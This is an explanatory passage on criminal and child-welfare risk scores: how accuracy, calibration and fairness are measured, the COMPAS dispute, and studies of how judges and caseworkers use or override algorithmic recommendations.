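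Age strongly affects the score. The guide gives the example of a 51-year-old man with five earlier arrests for violence or weapons, who was first arrested at 33. His score for violent reoffending is 3, but it would be 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. The guide says that a low score for a man with a violent past does not mean the formula has failed, but it also recommends considering an override in such cases. That advice is risky because the man's violent past is already in the score, so a judge who raises his risk because of it counts the same fact twice. In Meehl's broken-leg example, an override was justified because the formula did not take the broken leg into account.

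Neither instrument has much in common with the image-reading AI in the medical experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk assessment instruments in use rest on older statistical methods, and could identify only one real application of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Tests of whether machine learning would predict crime better than the older methods have had mixed results. Machine learning is most useful for data with complicated patterns, such as images and text, and a short list of facts about a person's age and criminal record may contain few such patterns.

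Even a simple formula needs accurate data. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* points out that COMPAS can use up to 137 variables, many entered by hand, and describes documented cases in which errors in someone's criminal record produced a wrong score. The PSA uses only nine facts, so a defendant can check them much more easily.

### How well the scores rank people

The share of predictions that are right is a misleading measure when the outcome is rare. If police rearrest 5 percent of defendants, a formula that predicts "no rearrest" for everyone is right 95 percent of the time but does not help a judge identify who is more likely to be rearrested. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC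 of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose three defendants with scores of 8, 6 and 3 reoffend, and four with scores of 7, 4, 2 and 1 do not. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The 8 is higher than all four non-reoffenders' scores, the 6 is higher than three of them and the 3 is higher than two, so the reoffender has the higher score in nine pairs. The AUC is 9/12 = 0.75.

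Real instruments seldom do better than that. In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the AUCs as 0.64 to 0.73. For instruments used at sentencing, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*. They counted only studies of more than 500 people by researchers who had not helped develop the instrument. COMPAS had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.74 in the studies its maker lists.

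Reviewers describe these similar figures differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the predictions typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call them "poor to moderate". The AUC is more informative than either label. At an AUC of 0.70, the score ranks the wrong person as higher risk in three out of ten pairs, where each pair has one person who reoffends and one who doesn't.

Risk assessment instruments may perform worse in a new place than they did in published studies. Fazel and colleagues found that small studies and those by an instrument's own developers tended to report higher AUCs. They rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias, although they concede that the checklist they used was written for medicine and may be too strict. They found no eligible studies for two of the 11 instruments they looked for.

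An instrument can also predict one outcome but not another. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (Policy Research Associates, 2025), a local test in South Dakota, found that the PSA's scores distinguished fairly well between people at higher and lower risk of a new arrest, but not between those more and less likely to miss a hearing. A judge there should give some weight to the score for new arrests and very little to the one for missed hearings.

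### Whether the probabilities are right

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A formula that gave everyone half their true probability of reoffending would have the same AUC as one that gave the true probabilities, but anyone who took its probabilities literally would release too many people. Checking the formula's calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, would reveal this error. Of the people to whom a well-calibrated formula gives a 10 percent risk, about 10 percent reoffend.

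Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues found reported calibration, measured as the ratio of predicted to observed reoffenders. Both concerned Static-99, an instrument for sexual offences. In one study, the instrument predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as were observed. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, with a margin of error that included 1, or perfect calibration. Fazel and colleagues note that readers cannot tell from an AUC alone whether a "high risk" group reoffends at a rate of 30 percent or 70 percent.

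To weigh a risk score of 8 against other evidence, anyone using it needs to know what that score means locally. Local records can show this. In New York, DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency, followed 16,303 people on probation outside New York City and found that the share rearrested rose with each step on the COMPAS scale. A court with local figures like these could show judges the observed rearrest rate next to the score.

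### What a flag is worth

In a group of 1,000 defendants where 200 would be rearrested if released, an instrument with an AUC in this range might flag 60 percent of those 200 and 30 percent of the other 800.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not rearrested | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Only 120 of the 360 flags, or one in three, are right. A judge who reads "high risk" as "will probably be rearrested" is therefore wrong about most of the people flagged. The flag still gives some information, because flagged defendants have a 33 percent risk, compared with 12.5 percent for the others. If ties count as half, the flag's AUC is 0.65, which is within the range of both reviews.

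Whether 240 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to flagged defendants. If they receive a text message reminding them of their court date, a false alarm does almost no harm. If they go to jail, 240 people lose their freedom, and perhaps their jobs, to prevent 120 rearrests. Validation studies can't determine where to set the threshold for a flag, since that depends on how a society weighs these harms.

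The flag is twice as common among defendants who will be rearrested as among those who will not, so it doubles the odds of rearrest from 1:4 to 1:2. An opposing clue of the same strength cancels it. For example, if a steady job is half as common among flagged defendants who will be rearrested as among flagged defendants who will not, a flagged defendant with a steady job is back at odds of 1:4, or a 20 percent risk. A judge therefore needs much less evidence to set aside a typical risk score than a doctor needs to overrule a very accurate AI, but the judge must still be right about which clues predict rearrest.

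Flags are less reliable when the outcome is rare. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, report that typically fewer than 1 to 3 percent of people released before trial are rearrested for a violent crime. If the rate is 2 percent and the instrument flags the same shares as before, it produces 12 correct flags and 294 false ones, so about one flag in 25 is correct.

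Critics of the instruments conclude that nobody can usefully predict violence before trial. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that the scores predict it much better than chance. Both sides are partly right in the example, where flagged defendants are more than three times as likely as the others to be rearrested for violence, but 96 percent of those flagged will not be. Courts could reasonably use the flag to decide who gets closer supervision, but the flag alone is a poor reason to jail someone.

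### Rearrest is not reoffending

All these figures come from comparing predictions with official records, which miss many crimes and depend on where the police look. Suppose that 30 percent of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence after release. Police catch half of these offenders in the first neighbourhood and a third in the second, so the records show rearrest rates of 15 and 10 percent. A formula developed on these records may rate people with characteristics common in the first neighbourhood as riskier. A validation study that also counts rearrests will seem to confirm this mistake, because its data are distorted in the same way.

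Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who defend the instruments, accept that official records contain racial bias. They recommend testing scores against convictions, filed charges and people's own reports of what they have done, as well as arrests. They add that judges without a score rely on the same records. This is a fair argument against returning to unaided judgement, but it does not make the scores more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed hearings, which depend less on how heavily the police patrol an area.

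Records can also miss people who move. Ten of the 16 large independent studies that Fazel and colleagues examined had this problem. American researchers usually had access to only one state's records, so someone arrested in another state counted as not having reoffended.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Another difficulty is that researchers can see whether defendants would be rearrested only if judges release them. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge detains 40, partly because of things the formula leaves out, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse. Of the 60 released, 12 (20 percent) are rearrested.

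If the judge's reasons were good, perhaps 20 of the 40 detained defendants would have been rearrested if released, and the true rate for this score is 32 percent. If the reasons had nothing to do with risk, about eight would have been rearrested, and the true rate is 20 percent. The records are the same in both cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes validation studies less certain, and it is a bigger problem for comparing the formula with the judge, because that comparison depends on whether the judge was right about the people detained.

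Some studies assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac that made this assumption for Virginia, where an instrument recommends which offenders to divert from prison. The simulation suggested that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. The true increase would be larger if Virginia's judges had good reasons for imprisoning the people they did.

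### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, and the debate that followed changed how researchers think about fairness. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared defendants' scores with what happened over the next two years. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 people who were scored before trial.

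By their count, 61 percent of the predictions of reoffending were right, compared with only 20 percent of the predictions of violent reoffending. Low figures like the second are normal for rare outcomes, as the example with 2 percent showed.

ProPublica's main criticism was that the errors favoured white defendants over Black defendants. It found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classified as a higher risk of violent reoffending. White defendants who did commit another violent offence were 63 percent more likely than Black ones to have been classified as low risk. Northpointe replied that its scores were fair by another standard, because a high score was about as likely to be right for a Black defendant as for a white one.

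Northpointe and ProPublica used standards that usually conflict. Northpointe's standard, equal predictive value, requires that the same share of flags be correct in each group. ProPublica's standard, equal error rates, requires that people who will not reoffend be equally likely to be flagged in each group, and that people who will reoffend be equally likely to be missed. In the table below, an instrument flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend in each group, and 60 percent of its flags are correct in each.

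| Per 1,000 people in each group | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A person who will not be rearrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although a flag means the same thing in both. The group with the higher base rate has more true alarms. To keep the same share of flags right, it must also have more false alarms, and these fall on a smaller number of people who will not be rearrested. In general,

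false positive rate = detection rate × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value

If predictions have the same detection rate and predictive value in two groups, they can have the same false positive rate only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions contain no false alarms.

Equal error rates also have a drawback. If the instrument in the example had a false positive rate of 17 percent in both groups and still detected 60 percent of future cases, 78 percent of flags would be correct in the first group and 60 percent in the second. Judges who responded to every flag in the same way would then treat people with different risks alike.

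The conflict is arithmetical, so it also applies to judges who sort people into high and low risk without software. But it does not justify every disparity, because part of the difference in recorded base rates may come from policing. An instrument that meets Northpointe's standard of fairness on arrest records might therefore fail it if researchers could count actual offences.

The choice between the standards depends partly on the purpose. Someone using a score as evidence about one defendant needs a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours equal predictive value. There is good reason to look at error rates when asking whether the burden of wrongful detention falls evenly.

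ProPublica's findings may not hold for other instruments and places. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin cite several papers that criticise its analysis, and studies elsewhere that do not consistently find the same pattern. The review by Desmarais and colleagues found that instruments generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three comparisons found clearly lower accuracy for defendants of colour. In Pennington County, the PSA predicted outcomes better for white people than for Native Americans. Most such studies examine only whether scores predict equally well in each group, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

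### Compared with people in experiments

An AUC of 0.65 or 0.70 is modest, but the older studies that Meehl and Grove collected suggest that it would still be higher than a judge's. More recent experiments give ordinary people short descriptions of real defendants and compare their predictions with a formula's.

The most famous of these studies, by Dressel and Farid in 2018, seemed to show that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design inflated participants' accuracy by letting them learn immediately after each prediction whether it was right. This feedback lets people discover how common reoffending is and which facts are associated with it. People did considerably worse in experiments without immediate feedback, including one by Lin and others in 2020.

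The conditions without feedback are closer to a judge's situation. A judge may never find out what happened to a defendant, and never learns what someone kept in jail would have done if released.

The short descriptions also help people because they contain only a few facts, all relevant and always in the same order. A real judge has police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court to consider, often in a hearing of a few minutes. Some of this material predicts reoffending, but much of it may not. An experiment that leaves it all out cannot show whether it makes judges more or less accurate overall.

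Judges may not weigh much of the information available to them. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple rule with two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If judges use two factors while the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine, having more information helps them less than it seems to.

### Compared with real judges

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and others tried to make the comparison with actual bail decisions from New York City. They trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested. To deal with the missing outcomes of detained people, they used the fact that the court randomly assigned cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others.

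In a hypothetical example, two judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants, so the two groups are alike. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 miss one.

To match the strict judge's release rate, the algorithm would detain the 100 riskiest of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released. Since all 900 were in fact released, the records show that 55 of those 100 missed a hearing. The remaining 800 had 125 missed hearings, compared with the strict judge's 150. The algorithm therefore does better at the same release rate, and this comparison doesn't require guessing what a detained person would have done.

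This method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so for them Kleinberg and his co-authors tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have known. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* also gives a reduction of 24.7 percent for failures to appear, and one of 11.1 percent for rearrests.

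The judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. The extra people detained by strict judges came from every level of predicted risk, rather than just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release.

Judges also relied too much on the current charge. They tended to release risky defendants whose latest charge was minor, and to treat low-risk defendants with a serious charge as dangerous. The COMPAS violence score leaves out the current offence because, according to the tool's guide, the company's research found that it does not help to predict violence in general.

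A model that imitated the judges' decisions would also have reduced crime more than the judges did. This suggests that judges, like Goldberg's clinicians, apply their own standards inconsistently.

The simulated gains are probably larger than a real court could expect. The simulations assume that the algorithm makes the decision, but a real judge would see its advice and might ignore it. They also assume that judges want only to prevent missed hearings and crime. A judge who releases a risky mother because her children need her may have predicted her risk correctly. Kleinberg and his co-authors chose bail because the law gives judges few other aims there. Their results held up when they allowed for defendants' jobs and marriages, but they could not rule out every such motive.

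Their algorithm was also more sophisticated than the instruments courts use. One of these, the PSA, has done less well against judges. Ben-Michael and others used data from a randomized trial and found that its bail recommendations were wrong more often than judges' unaided decisions and were needlessly harsh.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The other 80 percent may have made such mistakes too.

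Results improved when an algorithm decided only the kinds of case in which judges made systematic errors. When it decided every case, whether results improved depended on how one weighed the harm of detention against the harm of misconduct. Courts may therefore gain most from using scores in the cases judges find hardest, such as those of high-risk defendants facing minor charges.

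## What judges and caseworkers do with risk scores

A score that predicts rearrest moderately well should influence a judge without settling the decision. Researchers have run tests, first with volunteers and then in courts and child-welfare offices, to see whether people who are shown such scores improve on them, ignore them or defer to them.

### Lay people with a score

Green and Chen (2019) asked people online to predict how defendants would behave before trial, or whether borrowers would repay a loan, with the help of a risk score. The study presented the score in several ways, but in every version participants could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the score's were, and they did not adjust their reliance on the score to how well it performed.

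Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) looked for anchoring, in which a score pulls people's predictions towards it. They found no anchoring among lay people predicting rearrest, but most participants took less than ten seconds per case. Participants also often predicted a rearrest when they put its likelihood well below 50 percent, so their yes/no answers were a poor guide to what they believed. Because participants answered so quickly and had nothing at stake, the study is weak evidence about judges.

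### Judges who override the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge read a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missed hearings and one for new arrests. The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release.

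Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because a judge can agree with a score and still reject the recommendation. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest scores would have missed a hearing or been rearrested. A judge who followed the scores but used a different cutoff from the recommendation would have released the same 80 people, so any difference in results must come from ranking defendants differently.

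Some of those 80 were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. The researchers estimated those outcomes using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg had in New York. For each cutoff, they plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people released, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone below the cutoff.

By this method, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16 percent. The results were similar when the researchers counted missed hearings, new arrests or violent arrests alone, so the judges had not simply sacrificed accuracy on minor misconduct to prevent serious crime.

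Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have misbehaved if everyone had been released, compared with 15.9 percent of those the judges did release. The standard error of the 14.7 percent figure alone is one percentage point, so the 1.2-point gap could be due to chance.

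The judges took the algorithm's recommendations into account. Their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Every judge saw the scores, so the study cannot show whether judges would have done better or worse without them.

### What the better judges used

Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode it about equally often, at the same scores and for defendants with similar records. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the weaker judges lost accuracy by overriding the algorithm in the wrong cases rather than by overriding it too often.

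The researchers then modelled each group's decisions using the facts that the algorithm also used. Goldberg had built similar models of clinicians' judgements, and they were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves. The weaker judges likewise did worse than the model of their own decisions, but the better judges did better than theirs. When the better judges departed from their usual pattern, they must therefore have been responding partly to useful information, not just adding noise.

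The report contained some of this information, although the formula left it out. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or about whom a court officer had noted a specific danger, although both facts did predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, and the weaker ones to demographic facts such as race.

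The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not clearly change after such cases.

Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges, because a judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

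The better judges may have succeeded partly by changing what defendants did, as well as by predicting it. They were 13 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to order supervision before trial, and nine points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. The weaker judges were ten points more likely to demand money. Supervision or treatment may have prevented some missed hearings and crime.

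### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Testing whether a score helps requires a group of cases in which the judge doesn't see it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge either released the defendant on a signed promise to return or demanded cash bail. The researchers randomly chose whether the judge in each case saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-fact checklist described earlier.

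The counts below come from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

When judges were not shown the recommendation, they still made the recommended decision in 70 percent of cases. Showing it to them raised the figure by only about six percentage points, so they would have made most of the matching decisions anyway. The recommendation slightly changed which people had to pay bail, with almost no effect on the total number.

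To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, the researchers needed to count needless demands for bail, meaning those made of people who would not have been rearrested if released without it. Nobody can observe this number directly, but random assignment made the two groups of cases alike, so about the same share of each would not have been rearrested if released without bail. Suppose that share is 75 in every 100. If judges release 60 of those 75 people without bail when they don't have the PSA, and 62 when they do, they have demanded bail needlessly from 15 and 13 people. A different guess for the 75 would change both figures equally, so the difference of two does not depend on the guess.

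Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in needless bail, in releases followed by a new arrest, or in the two combined. This does not rule out a small benefit. If the recommendation changed about six decisions in 100 and was right in 60 percent of those cases, it would correct 3.6 errors and introduce 2.4. A trial of this size could easily miss that net reduction of about one error per 100 decisions. The published results are also interim and cover only about 40 percent of the enrolled cases.

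The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The table shows that the PSA would have demanded bail from 195 people whom the judges released. If a quarter of them were rearrested, as in the trial as a whole, 146 of these demands would have been needless and 49 justified. The PSA would also have released 89 people from whom the judges demanded bail, and nobody knows how many would have been rearrested if released. Even if none would have been, making all 89 of the judges' demands needless, the PSA would have made 146 − 89 = 57 more needless demands than the judges.

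The comparison is closer when all errors are counted together. In that best case for the PSA, its 57 extra needless bail demands would be almost offset by 49 fewer releases followed by a new arrest. Using a more refined calculation, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone was clearly harsher than the judges. They concluded that judges' decisions were preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. The results were inconclusive at lower ratios, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tested. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts.

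### Why the algorithm won in one city and lost in another

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm's ranking at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, and judges demanded it in about 25 percent. The same algorithm can do better than judges in the first comparison but worse in the second, as in this invented example with 100 defendants, 25 of whom would be rearrested if released.

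| | Bail demanded | Needless bail | Released and rearrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Algorithm's recommendations | 36 | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Same algorithm, demanding bail as often as the judge | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The algorithm ranks people better than the judge does, but its recommendations lead to more errors because they are too strict. A court with such an algorithm could keep the scores and change the cutoff. We don't know whether the PSA would make fewer errors than Dane County's judges if it recommended bail as often as they set it, because the trial's published analysis did not include that comparison.

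The instruments and decisions also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its own instrument from local data and updated it several times, while the PSA is a national instrument. Angelova and colleagues counted anyone who got out of jail as released, including people who paid bail, and counted both missed hearings and new arrests as misconduct. In Dane County, the decision was whether to require cash bail, and the main outcome was a new arrest.

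The judges also worked under different conditions. In the city, they usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they rarely asked the defendant anything. A judge with little information beyond what the algorithm used has few good reasons to override it. So neither study shows that judges in general are better or worse than algorithms.

### A recommendation that adds no new information

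A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the judge any new information about the defendant. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that this happened in Kentucky, which already used a checklist of twelve questions with a maximum of 24 points. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, by far the most of any item (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). A court officer told the judge over the phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the exact score.

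In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The risk-score formula stayed the same, and the law made no recommendation for people at high risk. Relative to the trend in high-risk cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk cases in which judges did not require money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. Judges still went against the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered.

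Part of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they could previously ignore. Albright therefore compared defendants with 13 and 14 points, who have almost the same risk but fall on opposite sides of the line between moderate and high.

| Effect of falling just below the line | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the law, when only the risk level changed | 6.5 |
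| After the law, when the recommendation changed too | 12.7 |
| Difference | 6.2 |

Just above the line, 16 percent of defendants did not have to post money, so the recommendation appears to have raised lenient decisions by about 40 percent (6.2/16). From a similar comparison at the line between low and moderate risk, Albright estimated that judges had used the risk level in only about 80 percent of cases before the law. If the word "moderate" explained the whole earlier difference, its full effect would be 6.5/0.8 = 8.1 points. A fifth of that, 1.6 points, would come from judges who had just begun to use the risk level, leaving 4.6 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of about 29 percent. Albright gives the range as 30 to 40 percent.

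The recommendation also affected decisions about people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges can have learned little about these defendants from the word "low", but lenient decisions rose by about 15 points. Albright thinks the law made leniency safer for judges, who could share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Alternatively, judges may have seen the recommendation as the legislature's view of how much risk to accept, and deferred to the law rather than to the algorithm.

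Albright also cites work by Hausman on American immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities stopped the software from recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of recommendations than the Kentucky result.

### How much outcomes changed, and for how long

Judges in Kentucky changed the bail they set much more than who was released. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. But according to the American Constitution Society (2018), the overall release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Dropping bail for someone who would have paid it saves that person money but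 doesn't increase the number of people released.

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the law found that even these changes did not last, as judges gradually returned to their old habits. It also found that missed hearings and new crimes increased with the additional releases.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges saw risk scores when they sentenced people for felonies. People with high scores received longer sentences than before and those with low scores received shorter ones, but the judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

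The judges' leniency towards young defendants partly explains this result. Youth raises the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is high-risk and still think a short sentence is just. Counting this as a failure to use the score assumes that the only purpose of sentencing is to prevent crime. This objection applies less to the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

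The fading may mean that judges paid less attention to the scores once these were no longer new. It could also mean that judges learned from experience that the scores were not worth much, although they seldom hear what happened to the people they sentenced.

The best results come from a large county in Texas. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that after the county adopted a risk score, judges released more people without requiring money and fewer people stayed in jail before trial. Violent offences by released defendants did not increase, though other offences may have risen slightly. These results are better than Kentucky's, but they mainly show that a score can make judges more lenient. Showing that judges also made better choices about whom to release would require a comparison with equally lenient judges who had no score.

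Court-wide averages also hide large differences between judges. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges vary widely in how closely they follow recommendations, and follow them inconsistently for different types of defendants. The summary also says that Kentucky's instrument increased racial disparities, but Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across the state's regions.

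### Whether judges rely on scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that there is no sign of over-reliance in the courts. The override rates support this conclusion. Judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain in the mid-Atlantic city, almost half of the PSA's recommendations for cash bail, and more than half of Kentucky's recommendations for leniency.

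But a high override rate can't show that judges were right to accept the recommendations they didn't override. Albright's result is evidence that a recommendation influences some judges even when it contains no new information about risk, because two defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike and only one benefits from the recommendation.

Whether this influence amounts to over-reliance depends on whether the extra lenient decisions were mistakes. Albright did not measure whether those defendants went on to miss hearings or commit crimes. Stevenson found that both increased, but this does not show that the decisions were mistakes, because releasing more people usually has this effect and may still be worthwhile. The review's conclusion is therefore sound as a claim about wholesale deference, but the evidence does not rule out that judges sometimes follow a recommendation against their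 own better judgement.

In the one court where researchers measured the quality of judges' overrides, most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm's ranking more closely. This supports the view that people defer too little, except for the judges who had found useful facts that the formula left out.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer uses the family's records to produce a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For some time, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, and staff saw wrong scores without being told. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the decisions staff made.

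Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even among the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. Their decisions had changed when the system was introduced, so they were not just ignoring it. This is some of the best evidence that professionals can use a score in their real work and still resist its errors.

The screeners could have done this without suspecting a fault, because they had heard the allegations and could look at the family's records. Suppose a family should have scored 6 but the screen showed 16. A screener who weighs both the score and their own impression is less likely to investigate this family than a family whose correct score is 16, because the rest of the evidence is less worrying.

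The software fault also produced errors that were unusually easy for screeners to resist, because it didn't affect what they heard or read. Their errors and the computer's therefore overlapped little. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family, for example because an abusive parent has never come to the authorities' attention. The screener sees the same clean record that the score was based on, and is much less likely to notice that mistake.

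## What makes people better at judging machine advice

The screeners at the child-abuse hotline could resist wrong scores because they had other evidence about each family. Designers who can't give users better evidence try to change how users treat the evidence they have. These designers explain the advice, slow users down, display the system's confidence, train users or hold them to account.

Any of these remedies can reduce commission errors simply by making people more sceptical of all advice. In the earlier example with independent errors, each hundred cases include 18 disagreements in which the aid is right and 8 in which the person is right. Suppose a remedy lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by 10. It prevents 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 errors and causes 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, so accuracy falls slightly. With this aid, a remedy improves accuracy only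 if the drop in acceptance of wrong advice is more than 2.25 times the drop in acceptance of right advice.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help users judge whether a system had good reasons for its advice, but when the advice is wrong, they may only make the system look competent. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They see more promise in getting users to check the advice themselves. Results also differ between studies. Ziadeh and Knoche found some in which evidence against a recommendation made users consider the recommendation for longer, and another in which it only added to their mental workload.

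Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tested whether explanations can backfire. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had tampered with the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback.

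Participants made an average of 1.0 harmful switches (from a right answer to a wrong one) and 0.6 helpful switches (from wrong to right). Those who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency encourages people to rely on wrong advice without helping them to recognise right advice. But the overall association with perceived transparency was almost the same for harmful switches (a standardised coefficient of 0.173) as for helpful ones (0.174), so people who found the AI transparent apparently followed its advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

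It is also unclear whether transparency caused this. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent the AI seemed, and someone who already likes AI may both call it transparent and follow it. The explanations themselves had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches, which could be due to chance. The excess of harmful switches also doesn't show that people were worse at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. If 62 percent of their first answers were right, and the AI's errors were independent of theirs, they would have been right in 62 percent of disagreements. Switching equally often when they were right and when they were wrong would then produce the observed ratio.

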